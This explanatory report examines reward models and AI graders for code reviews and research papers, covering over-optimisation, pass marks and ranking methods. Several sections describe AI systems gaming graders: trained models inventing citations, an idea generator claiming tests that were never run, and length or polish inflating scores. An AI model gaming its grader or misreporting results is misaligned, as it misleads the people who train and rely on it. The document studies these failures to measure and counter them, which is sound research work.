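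Ignored comments are also unreliable as examples of bad comments. A language model sorted the 283 disliked comments on papers and classified 63 as correct points that the author had dismissed. The researchers' checks suggest that some of these were minor, but a grader trained on users' reactions would count all 63 as failures.

A company could measure the effect of its comments better by withholding some at random and recording how often programmers change the relevant lines anyway. If they changed 25% of the lines when the comment was withheld and 40% when it was shown, only about 15 of every 100 comments shown would have led to a change. Experienced programmers could then examine a sample of the changes, using the tests and the rest of the project, to see how many had improved the code.

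## What happens when a model is trained to raise its score

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from work that nobody had selected or rewritten to raise its score. When a developer uses the score to choose among outputs or to train the model that writes them, people see the outputs that the grader rates highest. The grader is wrong more often about those than about ordinary outputs.

### Why selection favours a grader's mistakes

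Suppose a grader's score for a code review is the review's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error vary by the same amount. This grader picks the better of two reviews 75% of the time, more often than the graders trained on scientists' ratings agreed with the scientists. If a developer has a model write 16 reviews of one program and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will on average be 2.5 points above the mean, where a point is one standard deviation of true quality. Only 1.25 of those points come from higher quality. The rest come from error, because picking the highest score favors overrated reviews as well as good ones.

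Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for errors of this type:

expected quality above average = score above average × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If this were the only problem, choosing from more reviews would still help. With 1,000 reviews instead of 16, the winner's quality would rise from 1.25 to about 2.3 points. Its score would rise from 2.5 to 4.6, so the developer would still expect too much of it.

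Quality can fall when selection or training produces outputs unlike the ones people compared. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. Suppose raters compared reviews of 100 to 400 words, and the longer ones were usually better because they covered more of the code. The grader learns to give longer reviews higher scores. Its training examples included no 3,000-word reviews, so it may score one even higher, although few programmers would want to read it. In other experiments, the researchers had seen trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

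Researchers use the term over-optimisation for training that keeps raising the grader's score after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. Testing the grader on held-out pairs from the original data won't reveal this, because those pairs don't contain the unusual outputs that training produces.

### The 2022 experiment

Measuring over-optimisation with people would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality of answers to general requests. They used this model to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller graders, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the labelled pairs. They used each grader to select answers or to train the model that wrote them, and checked the results against the large model's scores.

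As they selected harder, true quality rose and then fell, while the small grader's score kept rising. For best-of-n selection, this formula fitted the true quality well:

true quality = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the selected outputs differ from what the original model usually writes. The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the grader's errors cancel the gain. For best-of-n selection, the divergence depends only on n:

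divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

With 16 candidates, log n is 2.77 and (n − 1)/n is 0.94, so the divergence is about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and d is 1.35.

Quality peaks when d equals α/(2β). The table shows the formula's results for α = 1 and β = 0.25, values invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The peak is then at d = 2, which corresponds to about 147 candidates.

| Candidates (n) | Divergence in nats | d | True quality |
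|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 candidates is hardly better than choosing from four. The best number of candidates depends heavily on β. If β were 0.5, it would be about six. A developer who hasn't measured true quality doesn't know β, and so can't tell whether 16 candidates are too many or too few.

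Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its prediction for 60,000 and found that it held. That makes the formula more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. For reinforcement learning they found a slightly different one:

true quality = d × (α − β × log d)

Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve the same gain, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

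Larger graders had a smaller β, and more training comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the graders barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised true quality substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger writing model gained less from the grader because it started from a higher level, but it didn't over-optimise more. There was weak evidence that graders with the same loss on held-out pairs remain equally reliable under selection, so ordinary test results are of some use.

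The threshold of 2,000 comparisons is a concern for expert work. Lv and colleagues had fewer than 6,000 pairs of research reports, and Bao and colleagues had at most about 20,000 pairs of hypotheses for each quality. Today's language models start this training with far more knowledge than the models of 2022, so they may need fewer comparisons, but these datasets are still small.

The experiment also leaves out mistakes by human raters. It treated a model's scores as the truth, so the labels were correct by definition. A writing model can also raise its score by exploiting raters' mistakes. The 2022 curves measure only the gap between the grader and its labels, so with human labels, true quality could peak earlier.

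### What later work has confirmed and revised

Some developers train a model directly on preference pairs, with no separate grader, but this doesn't avoid the problem. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences stand in for true quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve.

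The 2022 study found that more comparisons help but gave no formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model the task as choosing the best of many answers whose true quality follows a bell curve, using only the results of earlier comparisons. They prove that the gain can't exceed this limit:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

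K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a request. The smaller of the two terms inside the bracket sets the limit. A developer who raises K past the other term increases the risk of over-optimisation with no possible gain.

Suppose p is 1%. With 5,000 comparisons, the second term is 4.6, which corresponds to best-of-n selection from about 270 candidates. With 50,000 comparisons, it is 6.9, or about 2,700 candidates. Ten times as many comparisons justify at most about ten times as many candidates. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well comparisons made for one request carry over to another. For research ideas, p may be very small, because comparing two hypotheses about tumours is little help in judging a hypothesis about voting. Thousands of expert comparisons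 spread over as many papers might then support only mild selection.

They tested the formula on answers to general requests, treating scores from Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the true quality. They trained graders of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had each grader choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests. For the smallest grader, the best quality reached rose almost exactly in line with the square root of log M. This curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0% and a straight line in M explained 57%, so for that grader the result shows only that returns diminish steeply. For the larger graders, the square root fitted significantly better than the plain logarithm when the labels had no noise.

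The trend held when random errors changed a third of the labels, more than the 27% estimated earlier for conference reviewers. This is encouraging for expert data, as long as the raters' errors are independent. However, the Nvidia model used as a stand-in for the truth has clear weaknesses. In the Themis team's tests, it was often wrong about which of two programs was faster. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted existing answers, and did not train a writing model. They name that training and the use of human preferences as the next things to test.

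### A model trained to propose ideas

The most direct example in research is Scientific Thinker, which Tong and colleagues trained to propose ideas that would score well with Scientific Judge, their citation predictor. Scientific Thinker takes the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It wrote eight ideas for each of 4,000 papers from the first seven months of 2025. The 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge compared all 28 pairs of ideas for each paper and predicted which idea in each pair would receive more citations. An idea's reward was its win rate, so one that won five of its seven comparisons got 5/7, or 0.71.

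Comparing ideas in pairs avoids having to score each one on its own, but the average reward doesn't show whether the ideas are getting better or worse. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average in a group is always 0.5. To see any change, Tong and colleagues had to compare the trained model with a fixed opponent.

Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) compared ideas from Scientific Thinker with ideas from the same model before training, and decided by majority vote which was better. The 30-billion-parameter Scientific Thinker won 81.5% of the comparisons on 200 further papers from the same months, and 83.0% on 200 papers from August to December 2025. The 4-billion-parameter version won 76.5% and 76.0%.

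These judges were only partly independent of the training reward. They were different models from Scientific Judge and might not share all its quirks, but they received the same prompt it had used in training, a prompt to predict which paper would have the higher citation count if both appeared at the same time. No person judged the ideas or carried them out in this evaluation. The results show that training on one model's citation predictions produced ideas that three other models also predicted would be cited more, but not that a scientist would find the ideas better or that they would work.

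Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on language models as judges. To support the method, they report that the three-model vote correctly predicted the more-cited paper in 84.4% of their test pairs. But those pairs contain published papers, and nobody had trained a model to make their abstracts appealing.

One of their comparisons suggests that citation data contributed less than the win rates imply. They trained another version of the larger model using an ordinary 4-billion-parameter language model, with no citation training, as the judge. That version still won 73.0% of comparisons on papers from the training months and 70.5% on later ones. Training without citation data therefore achieved between 60% and 75% of Scientific Thinker's lead over an even 50%. The training may partly have taught the model to write the kind of abstract that language models tend to pick.

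In one published example, Scientific Thinker was given a paper on the limits of one training method. It proposed a new method and claimed that tests on mathematics, coding and scientific problems had confirmed its benefits, though nobody had run these tests. The training didn't create this habit, since the model's idea from before training also described imaginary results, and the prompt had asked for something like an ordinary abstract. But a judge that predicts citations from abstracts can't discount results that don't exist. One judge preferred the new idea partly because it was "better-branded", which may well predict citations but isn't a reason to believe the method works.

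Experts in the study by Si and colleagues also rated AI ideas higher before anyone had tried them than afterward. A useful check on Scientific Thinker would be to show its ideas from before and after training to the researchers who wrote the original papers, without saying which are which, and then carry out a sample of both.

### What raises a score without improving the work

Length is the best-known shortcut to a higher score. Longer text often contains more claims, including false ones, as OpenAI found with CriticGPT's reviews. Weak models seem to rely on length more. The 2024 study of direct training found that smaller models, and models allowed to diverge less from their starting point, depended more on simple features like length.

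Polishing a paper's writing can also raise its score. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Prompted AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average, an increase far too large to be chance. Huang and Zhou describe the changes as mostly stylistic, with no new experiments.

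Some of the increase may be deserved, because clearer writing improves a paper and the rewriting model had seen the AI reviewers' comments on the original. Having people score both versions would help show how much the papers really improved. But the science was the same, so a score meant to measure it shouldn't have changed much. Rewriting also made the papers more alike, raising their average similarity in meaning by 6.5%. An editor who relied on such scores would encourage authors to write in one style.

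These reviewers were prompted language models, so the figure of 0.45 doesn't apply to preference models. A preference model trained on people's choices could be less or more sensitive to polish, depending on what its raters liked. The rewrite was also a single attempt, while reinforcement learning makes thousands and keeps whatever raises the score, so it could find larger gains.

### Fake citations

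References make an answer look well supported, and a reader who doesn't look them up can't tell which are invented. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether training encourages models to invent references. He registered his hypotheses and methods before querying any model, so that he couldn't choose a hypothesis to fit the results.

The study used 900 questions on US federal case law, medicine and other academic subjects. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source. Twelve openly available models from three families answered them. Each family had a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and three later versions: one after training to imitate example answers, one after training on preference pairs, and the final release.

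Naboulsi asked every question in several ways, including a neutral prompt and one that asked for at least two citations. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one citation that was fabricated or didn't support the claim.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| After further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate by 39.5 percentage points in the trained models and lowered it by 8.3 in the base models. Base models often ignore the request, and one gave a citation in only 5% of its answers, so their low rates don't show that they are careful. A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, fabricated more when asked for citations, so he treats the rise in the trained models as the finding.

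Length alone doesn't account for the effect, although a longer answer has room for more citations. To control for length, a third prompt asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources. In the trained models, the fabrication rate was 28.4 points higher with the request for citations than with this prompt, or 12.6 points higher under the original procedure for checking citations.

The main registered prediction failed. Naboulsi expected that if models invent references because training rewards it, fabrication would increase most steeply from one training stage to the next on questions with obscure sources. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones, but the increase wasn't significantly steeper than on questions with well-known sources. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect size he had planned for. Adding three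 more models raised that chance to 83%, and there was still no sign of the predicted pattern.

The graders also seem unlikely to be the main cause of the increase, because most of it came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. A model that imitates well-referenced answers may learn to produce references even when it knows none. But training on preference pairs did raise the number of citations per answer, by 53% to 75% in all three families.

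Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on only the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the trained models' answers 86% of the time, and holding the number of citations constant showed that it had been rewarding quantity. This shows how a grader that doesn't check sources would behave, but not that the graders used to train these models behaved the same way.

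He answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". The trained models may simply have been following the instruction to cite something. To find out, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards, for example rewarding one for every reference and another only for references that exist.

### Controlling length

A developer can subtract points for length or compare only outputs of similar length. SciRM's developers, for example, penalised evaluations that were very short or very long. Such corrections are easy to apply and stop the most obvious abuse, but the evidence that they prevent over-optimisation is poor. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the quality the models reached at a given divergence, but quality still fell with further training, and the correction may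 have made the fall worse.

One likely reason is that length is only one of the features a grader may overvalue. If a developer stops longer answers from scoring higher, training can still reward confident wording or a longer list of references. Naboulsi's equal-length prompt shows that such cues can affect a grader independently of length. A length penalty can also discourage useful work, since a review of a change with ten bugs should be longer than a review of a change with one.

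### Limiting the optimisation

Developers can also stop before quality starts to fall, which in best-of-n selection means using fewer candidates. In reinforcement learning, they usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model diverges from the original. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping early. At a given divergence, the model trained with the penalty scored higher with the small grader, but its true quality was no higher. They warn that this result could depend on their settings.

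A limit is therefore useful only if the developer knows roughly where to set it. The formula from 2026 relates the limit to the number of comparisons, but it contains p, which nobody has measured for research papers or code reviews. Copying a setting from another project is risky because β depends on the grader. The safest method is to save the model at several points during training and have people compare outputs from each point. If they prefer the outputs from step 400 to those from step 800, the training between those steps made the model's outputs worse, even if the grader's score rose.

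### Fresh labels from experts

The developer can also use expert comparisons to correct the grader. After training the writing model for a while, the developer asks experts to compare its new outputs, retrains the grader on their choices, and resumes training the writing model. The grader then has examples of the long reviews or heavily referenced reports that were missing from its first training set.

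Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of using a new grader for each round of training. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, true quality ends up β × d × log k higher than a single round would give. Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.05 and d is 10. One round gives a true quality of 0.85, two rounds give 1.20, and four give 1.54. Every doubling of the number of rounds adds the same 0.35, so the first few rounds add the most per round.

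They derived this result but didn't test it. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail at some point, because otherwise enough rounds could raise quality without limit. The new labels also don't reduce the ordinary random error that makes the winner's score too high. Atlassian's experience offers some practical support, since its filter for review comments became less reliable on new projects and recovered after retraining on more data. But in that case the projects had changed, and no model had been learning to exploit the filter.

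Expert labels are expensive, so it matters which outputs the experts see. Two hundred comparisons of high-scoring outputs would be enough to detect a drop in the grader's accuracy on them from 66% to 55%, because chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about 3.5 points in a sample of that size. The same number of comparisons between randomly chosen outputs could easily miss the problem. The new raters must also be able to recognise the fault, because if they share the first group's biases, their labels will confirm the grader's mistake.

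### Using several graders

Using several graders can help when they make different mistakes. Suppose three graders give one review scores of 9, 8 and 3, and all give another a 6. Averaging favours the first review, 6.7 to 6. A more cautious developer could use the lowest score and choose the second, because the two high scores may come from a mistake the third grader didn't make. Aouad and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which combining graders, or adjusting scores pessimistically, reduced over-optimisation. In one of them, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

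The benefit of averaging graders depends on how much their errors overlap, and for AI reviewers of papers the overlap looks large. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers' scores but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. If other AI reviewers were similar, averaging two of them would raise the correlation with human scores to about 0.17, and averaging any number would not raise it above about 0.21.

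In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), language models and experts judged individual points from reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. On whether a point was significant, chance-corrected agreement was 0.83 to 0.88 between models, but 0.43 to 0.55 between models and experts. The models may agree because they share a style of judgement, and a developer who saw three of them agree might mistake that for confirmation.

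Some sets of AI graders are less uniform. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compares six graders on 150 papers and reports rank correlations from 0.15 to 0.66 between their ratings. Errors are more likely to cancel out when correlations are low, but low correlations can also mean that some graders' ratings are mostly noise. Leniency also varied greatly, with four graders each rating at least 80% of the papers "weak accept" or better and the other two each doing so for at most 17%. Taking the lowest raw score would in effect leave the decision to the two harsh graders, so a developer should put the scores on a common scale before combining them.

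These results suggest combining graders that use different evidence, such as a preference model and a program that runs the code, rather than three language models with similar training. None of the results comes from training a writing model against several graders of research or code reviews.

### A check kept out of training

Gao and colleagues could detect the fall in quality only because they had a measure that was not used in selection. Such a measure has to come from people or from tests. For a code reviewer, it could be a set of programs with known bugs that the developer keeps out of training. For research reports, experts could compare outputs from before and after training without knowing which are which. Scientific Thinker's evaluation did not meet this standard because the final judges were given the same question as the training judge.

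Checks on facts can be more independent than checks on preference, but they also need testing. Naboulsi first used an automatic search to look up each citation in scholarly and legal databases. The search was right on only 46% of a sample he had checked by hand, partly because it couldn't distinguish an invented work from a real one missing from the databases. He then added a language model that searched the web, and later had to correct errors in that procedure too. A developer who rewarded models for passing the first version would have penalised them for citing some real but obscure papers.

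Expert judgments also become less independent as a check when a developer uses them to choose between versions of a model. If a developer trains 20 versions of a reviewer and publishes the one that experts like best, that version's result will tend to overstate its quality, because the version was chosen for that result. A new set of expert comparisons would give an unbiased estimate, provided that the developer doesn't use it to pick another version.

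## Turning a ranking into a pass mark

Even if nobody has trained a model to score well on it, a preference model only ranks work. An editor who has to accept or refuse a single report needs to know how good it is, not only that it is better than another report.

### Why the scores have no zero

Only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter, so anyone who fits them to comparisons has to choose a zero point by convention. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026) suggest making the scores of all papers in a pool add up to zero.

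Suppose an editor separately scores two pools of papers in this way, one full of prize-winners and one in which every paper has a fatal error. The average score is 0 in both. A score of 1.2 in either pool means that the judges should prefer the paper to an average one from the same pool 77% of the time. The editor would want to publish a paper with that score from the first pool and reject a paper with the same score from the second.

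A trained preference model avoids part of this problem. It scores each text separately, so a paper's score doesn't depend on which other papers arrive that month. But the training comparisons don't show what score a text needs to be acceptable, so the developer has to find that out some other way.

### A ranking of seven AI reviewers

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) compare seven AI systems that review papers. Their own system, also called ProReviewer, reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims to check. Each strength or weakness in its review must cite entries in that log. Five experienced conference reviewers compared pairs of reviews without knowing which system had written them. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices and reported the results on the scale used for Elo ratings in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning ten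 comparisons for every one lost.

The table gives the scores for grounding, which is how clearly a review identifies the part of the paper it criticises. The last column comes from a separate test in which the systems reviewed three versions of each of 115 papers, each version containing a different logical error.

| System | Grounding score | Inserted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 1272 | 27% |
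| TreeReview | 1118 | 19% |
| ReviewRL | 1042 | 17% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 1011 | 21% |
| AgentReview | 945 | 15% |
| DeepReview | 893 | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | 760 | 2% |

ProReviewer's lead of 512 points over CycleReviewer means that people should prefer ProReviewer's review about 95% of the time. The systems with higher scores also mostly found more errors. But ProReviewer still missed nearly three-quarters of them, and none of the seven systems would suit an author who needs a reviewer that catches most logical errors. You can't tell this from the scores in the middle column, because only the differences between them have meaning. Fang and colleagues centered the scale on 1000, but centering it on 2000 would have given the same predictions.

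The error test used a language model to decide whether each review had identified the inserted error, and when people checked a sample, 12% of the detections the model had credited were wrong. A review can also be useful without finding that error. But the test has a meaningful zero, because a system that finds no errors scores 0% however well other systems do.

### Direct scores and comparisons at the same mark

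Huang and Zhou tested how an LLM judge's scoring method affects acceptance decisions. In their main test, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the titles and abstracts of 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025.

For direct scoring, the model gave each paper a score from 1 to 10. For Elo comparison, it chose the better paper in each of 1,160 random pairs, and a program raised the winner's rating and lowered the loser's after each choice. Huang and Zhou then rescaled the final ratings so that the lowest became 1 and the highest became 10. They accepted papers that scored at least 6, and counted a decision as correct if the human reviewers' average score fell on the same side of 6.

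| Method | Rank correlation with human scores | Below-threshold papers rejected | Correct decisions | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 0.422 | 4.3% | 42.2% | 0.03 |
| Elo comparison | 0.410 | 66.4% | 64.2% | 0.27 |
| Rejecting everything | none | 100% | 60.3% | 0 |

The two methods ordered the papers about equally well, but they differed greatly in how many low-scoring papers they rejected, which the correlations did not reveal. Of the 140 papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, direct scoring rejected only 6, while Elo comparison rejected 93.

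Direct scoring failed because the model gave almost every paper a good score. About 97% of its scores were between 6 and 8, and 87 papers tied for the highest score. All three human reviewers gave a 1 to a paper on mapping the history of a scientific field. The model gave it a 7 and wrote that the topic was timely and the methods appeared sound.

Elo comparison did better partly because its ratings were stretched to fit a scale of 1 to 10. The lowest rating becomes 1 and the highest becomes 10, so a pass mark of 6 always falls five-ninths of the way up the range, even if every paper is excellent. Suppose the ratings run from 1200 to 1800. The pass mark is then 1533, and a paper rated 1500 fails. If the top paper is withdrawn and the next best is rated 1700, the pass mark drops to 1478 and the same paper passes.

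### Giving each method its own mark

To separate the order of the scores from their position on the scale, Huang and Zhou set each method's pass mark to reject about the same share of papers as the human scores did. They set the pass marks on all 11,513 scored ICLR 2025 submissions and checked the decisions on the 8,655 that authors had not withdrawn. They also tried a Swiss tournament, which pairs papers with similar records so far and scores each by its wins, ties and losses.

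| Method | Pass mark | Below-threshold papers rejected | Correct decisions | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 6 | 0.5% | 40.8% | 0.004 |
| Direct scoring | Matched | 66.9% | 57.7% | 0.112 |
| Elo comparison | 6 | 61.4% | 55.3% | 0.076 |
| Elo comparison | Matched | 62.7% | 55.6% | 0.079 |
| Swiss tournament | 6 | 80.6% | 58.1% | 0.061 |
| Swiss tournament | Matched | 62.8% | 55.6% | 0.078 |
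| Rejecting everything | None | 100% | 59.5% | 0 |

Raising the pass mark from 6 to about 7.7 made direct scoring the best method instead of the worst, without changing the order of the papers. Direct scoring then beat Elo comparison by a small margin that is unlikely to be due to chance, and it used about a quarter as many model calls. Elo comparison's earlier advantage therefore came from where its scores happened to fall relative to the pass mark.

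Averaging repeated ratings doesn't correct a misplaced pass mark. On the 232 papers, the average of five direct ratings correlated better with human scores than a single rating did (0.482 against 0.396). But with the pass mark at 6, kappa stayed at 0.05, because all five ratings were too high and so their average was too.

After 14 rounds of the Swiss tournament, many papers had identical records, and the matched pass mark fell within a group of 1,819 tied papers. The program had to divide this group arbitrarily. Human reviewers had scored 1,123 of these papers below 6 and 696 at 6 or above.

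None of the methods was right more often than a rule that rejects every paper, so none could safely make the decision alone. The scores may still contain information, because rejecting everything is right 59.5% of the time only because most submissions fall below the mark, and it would find no good papers. When Huang and Zhou used the conference's actual decisions as the standard, direct scoring with a matched mark beat rejecting everything by only 0.3 percentage points. A single human reviewer, compared with the average of the others, reached a kappa of 0.341, three times the best figure in the table.

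Kappa was much lower on the full set than on the 232 papers, which Huang and Zhou had chosen to spread across the scale. In the full set, 61% of the papers had human scores from 5 up to 7, close to the pass mark.

These results are most relevant to small prompted models that read abstracts. Two larger, openly available models did worse on the 232 papers, but only GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, was tested on the full set. A trained preference model, or a newer judge that reads the whole paper, could order papers better, but it would still need a pass mark in the right place.

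A pass mark also doesn't show whether the scores can rank the papers above it. Huang and Zhou checked this with citation counts for 126 of the papers. Among those the conference had accepted, human scores correlated with citations at 0.43, compared with about 0.1 for Elo comparison and 0.08 for direct scoring. Scoring papers in groups of five reached 0.33, but that result needs repeating because it comes from only 74 accepted papers.

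### What a quota does

Matching the reject rate requires knowing what share of the papers deserves rejection. A conference can base that share on past years or on the space it has. Similarly, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, had GPT-4o mini compare pairs of ICLR 2024 submissions, fitted Bradley-Terry scores, and accepted as many papers as the conference had, 2,235 of 7,158.

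The model's list included 41% of the papers that people accepted at ICLR 2024. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS 2021, where a second human committee accepted 48% of the papers accepted by the first. Neither figure is adjusted for chance. A random list of the same length as the model's would have included 31% of the accepted ICLR papers, so the model's list was only about ten percentage points better than random.

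A quota also doesn't guarantee the same standard in every field. The model accepted 56% of robotics papers and only 12% of learning theory papers, while human reviewers had accepted 32% and 50%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models may favour practical work or struggle with difficult mathematics. Giving each field as many places as the human reviewers gave it removes the imbalance and barely changes the chosen papers' average citations (19.0 instead of 20.0). But the editor then has to decide, without help from the ranking, how many good papers each field has produced.

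### How many sound papers reach the top

The quality of the pool can matter as much as the quality of the grader. Suppose a journal receives 200 AI-written papers, 20 of them sound, and publishes the 20 with the highest scores. Its grader scores a sound paper above an unsound one 69% of the time. Bao and colleagues reported 69% as the best agreement with scientists among their trained graders, but they measured agreement on the novelty of ideas, not the soundness of papers.

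If the scores of sound and unsound papers both follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average sound paper scores 0.70 standard deviations above the average unsound one. Because the curves overlap heavily and there are nine times as many unsound papers, a journal with 20 places publishes about 15 unsound papers and 5 sound ones. Even if it published only 10, about 7 would be unsound.

The table repeats the calculation for 20 places with other pools and graders.

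| Sound papers among the 200 | How often the grader puts a sound paper above an unsound one | Sound papers in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% (guessing) | 2 |
| 20 | 69% | 5 |
| 20 | 90% | 11 |
| 100 | 69% | 16 |
| 0 | Any | 0 |

The same grader's top 20 contains 5 sound papers when the pool is poor and 16 when it is good, and the editor can't tell from the ranking which pool it came from. A longer list doesn't help much, because to include 15 of the 20 sound papers in the poor pool, the journal would have to publish about 103 papers, 88 of them unsound.

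### Cycles

A ranking also requires consistent comparisons. Unlike a trained preference model, an LLM judge that compares texts directly can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Bradley-Terry model then gives all three the same score, as if the judge had found them equally good.

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the winner of a knockout depends on the schedule, because whichever paper sits out the first match wins the second. Such a cycle can also make a pass mark ambiguous. Suppose C is a paper that experts have judged barely acceptable. B passes because it beats C. A beats B but loses to C, so whether A passes depends on which comparison the editor uses.

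*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) looks for cycles in judges' choices among three chatbots' answers to the same instruction, with some trios of chatbots similar in strength and others far apart. *ELSPR* (2025), citing this and other work, reports that even GPT-4 produced enough cycles to make its preferences unreliable, and that trying six different prompts helped only a little. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes research in which cycles and the order in which a judge saw two items both made rankings less reliable. Most of this evidence comes from older judges and general text, so the rate of cycles among research papers could be higher or lower. A developer can measure this rate by having the judge make all three comparisons for a few hundred trios of papers.

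### The order of matches

Elo ratings have a further weakness, because they change after every match. With the settings that Huang and Zhou used, the update is:

new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the chance of winning implied by the two ratings before the match. Suppose papers A and B both start at 1500 and meet ten times. If A wins the first five matches and B the last five, A finishes at about 1475 and B at about 1525. If B wins the first five and A the last five, the final ratings are reversed. Later matches count for more, which makes sense for a chess player whose strength changes but not for a paper that stays the same.

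*Elo Uncovered* (2023) describes a test of how much Elo ratings depend on the order of results. The test shuffles the same 1,000 results between two language models many times, recalculates the ratings for each order and averages them. *When Elo Lies* (2026) found that a model's rating in programming contests could vary drastically with the order of submissions, the choice of contests and the randomness of the model's answers.

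Huang and Zhou's results show a similar instability for papers. They calculated ratings from an average of 15 comparisons per paper, then recalculated them after raising the average to 25. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.811, although they shared most of their comparisons. Some of the difference comes from which papers happened to be compared, and some may come from the order of the comparisons. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once removes the effect of order, as Huang and Zhou acknowledge, but the scores still have no fixed zero point.

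### Papers of known quality

An editor can give the scale a fixed point by adding anchors, which are papers whose quality experts have already judged. If the grader gives a barely acceptable anchor a score of 0.3 and a new paper 1.1, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would prefer the new paper 69% of the time. The editor can then describe the pass mark as "at least as good as these papers" instead of just a number.

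Huang and Zhou tried a version of this with an LLM judge. For each new paper, they showed it the three most similar papers from a set of 100 ICLR 2024 submissions, with their review scores, and asked it to use these as a guide when rating the new one. The ratings were even more generous than in direct scoring and correlated slightly less well with human scores.

They blame the choice of anchors. To make these reliable, they used only papers on which all the reviewers agreed, and few of those had very high or very low scores. That may be part of the reason, but the judge also seems to have made little use of the anchors it had. It gave a 7 to the paper that all three human reviewers scored 1, although the anchors for that paper had scores of 5, 3 and 3. Across the sample, its ratings had almost no relation to the anchors' scores.

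More directly, the developer can have the grader score the anchors exactly as it scores new work, and set the pass mark from the results. Huang and Zhou didn't test this method. Many of the anchors should be close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable, because beating a terrible paper is little evidence that new work is acceptable. The anchors should also include AI-written work from each field, in case the grader scores it differently from human work.

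Anchors put the mark in a sensible place, but they can't make the grader more accurate. In the journal example, if the mark were the average sound paper's score, the journal would reject half of the sound papers and accept 24% of the unsound ones. It would then publish about 10 sound papers and 43 unsound ones from the pool of 200.

### Letting raters refuse both

Raters can also supply a fixed point themselves if the developer lets them answer that neither item is acceptable. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes a reward model built on this idea. It treats refusing everything as an extra option with a score of 0, so an output with a positive score is one that people would accept more often than refuse if they saw it alone. For two outputs, A and B, the chance that a rater picks A is:

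P(A) = e^(score of A) / (1 + e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

The 1 in the denominator represents the option to refuse both. If A scores 0.8 and B scores −0.4, the rater picks A 57% of the time, B 17% and neither 26%. Adding 5 to both scores leaves A as far ahead of B, but the chance of refusing both falls to 0.2%. The refusal option therefore lets us use comparisons to tell a good pair from a bad one, which we can't do with ordinary Bradley-Terry comparisons. It also lets a best-of-n search return nothing when every candidate scores below 0.

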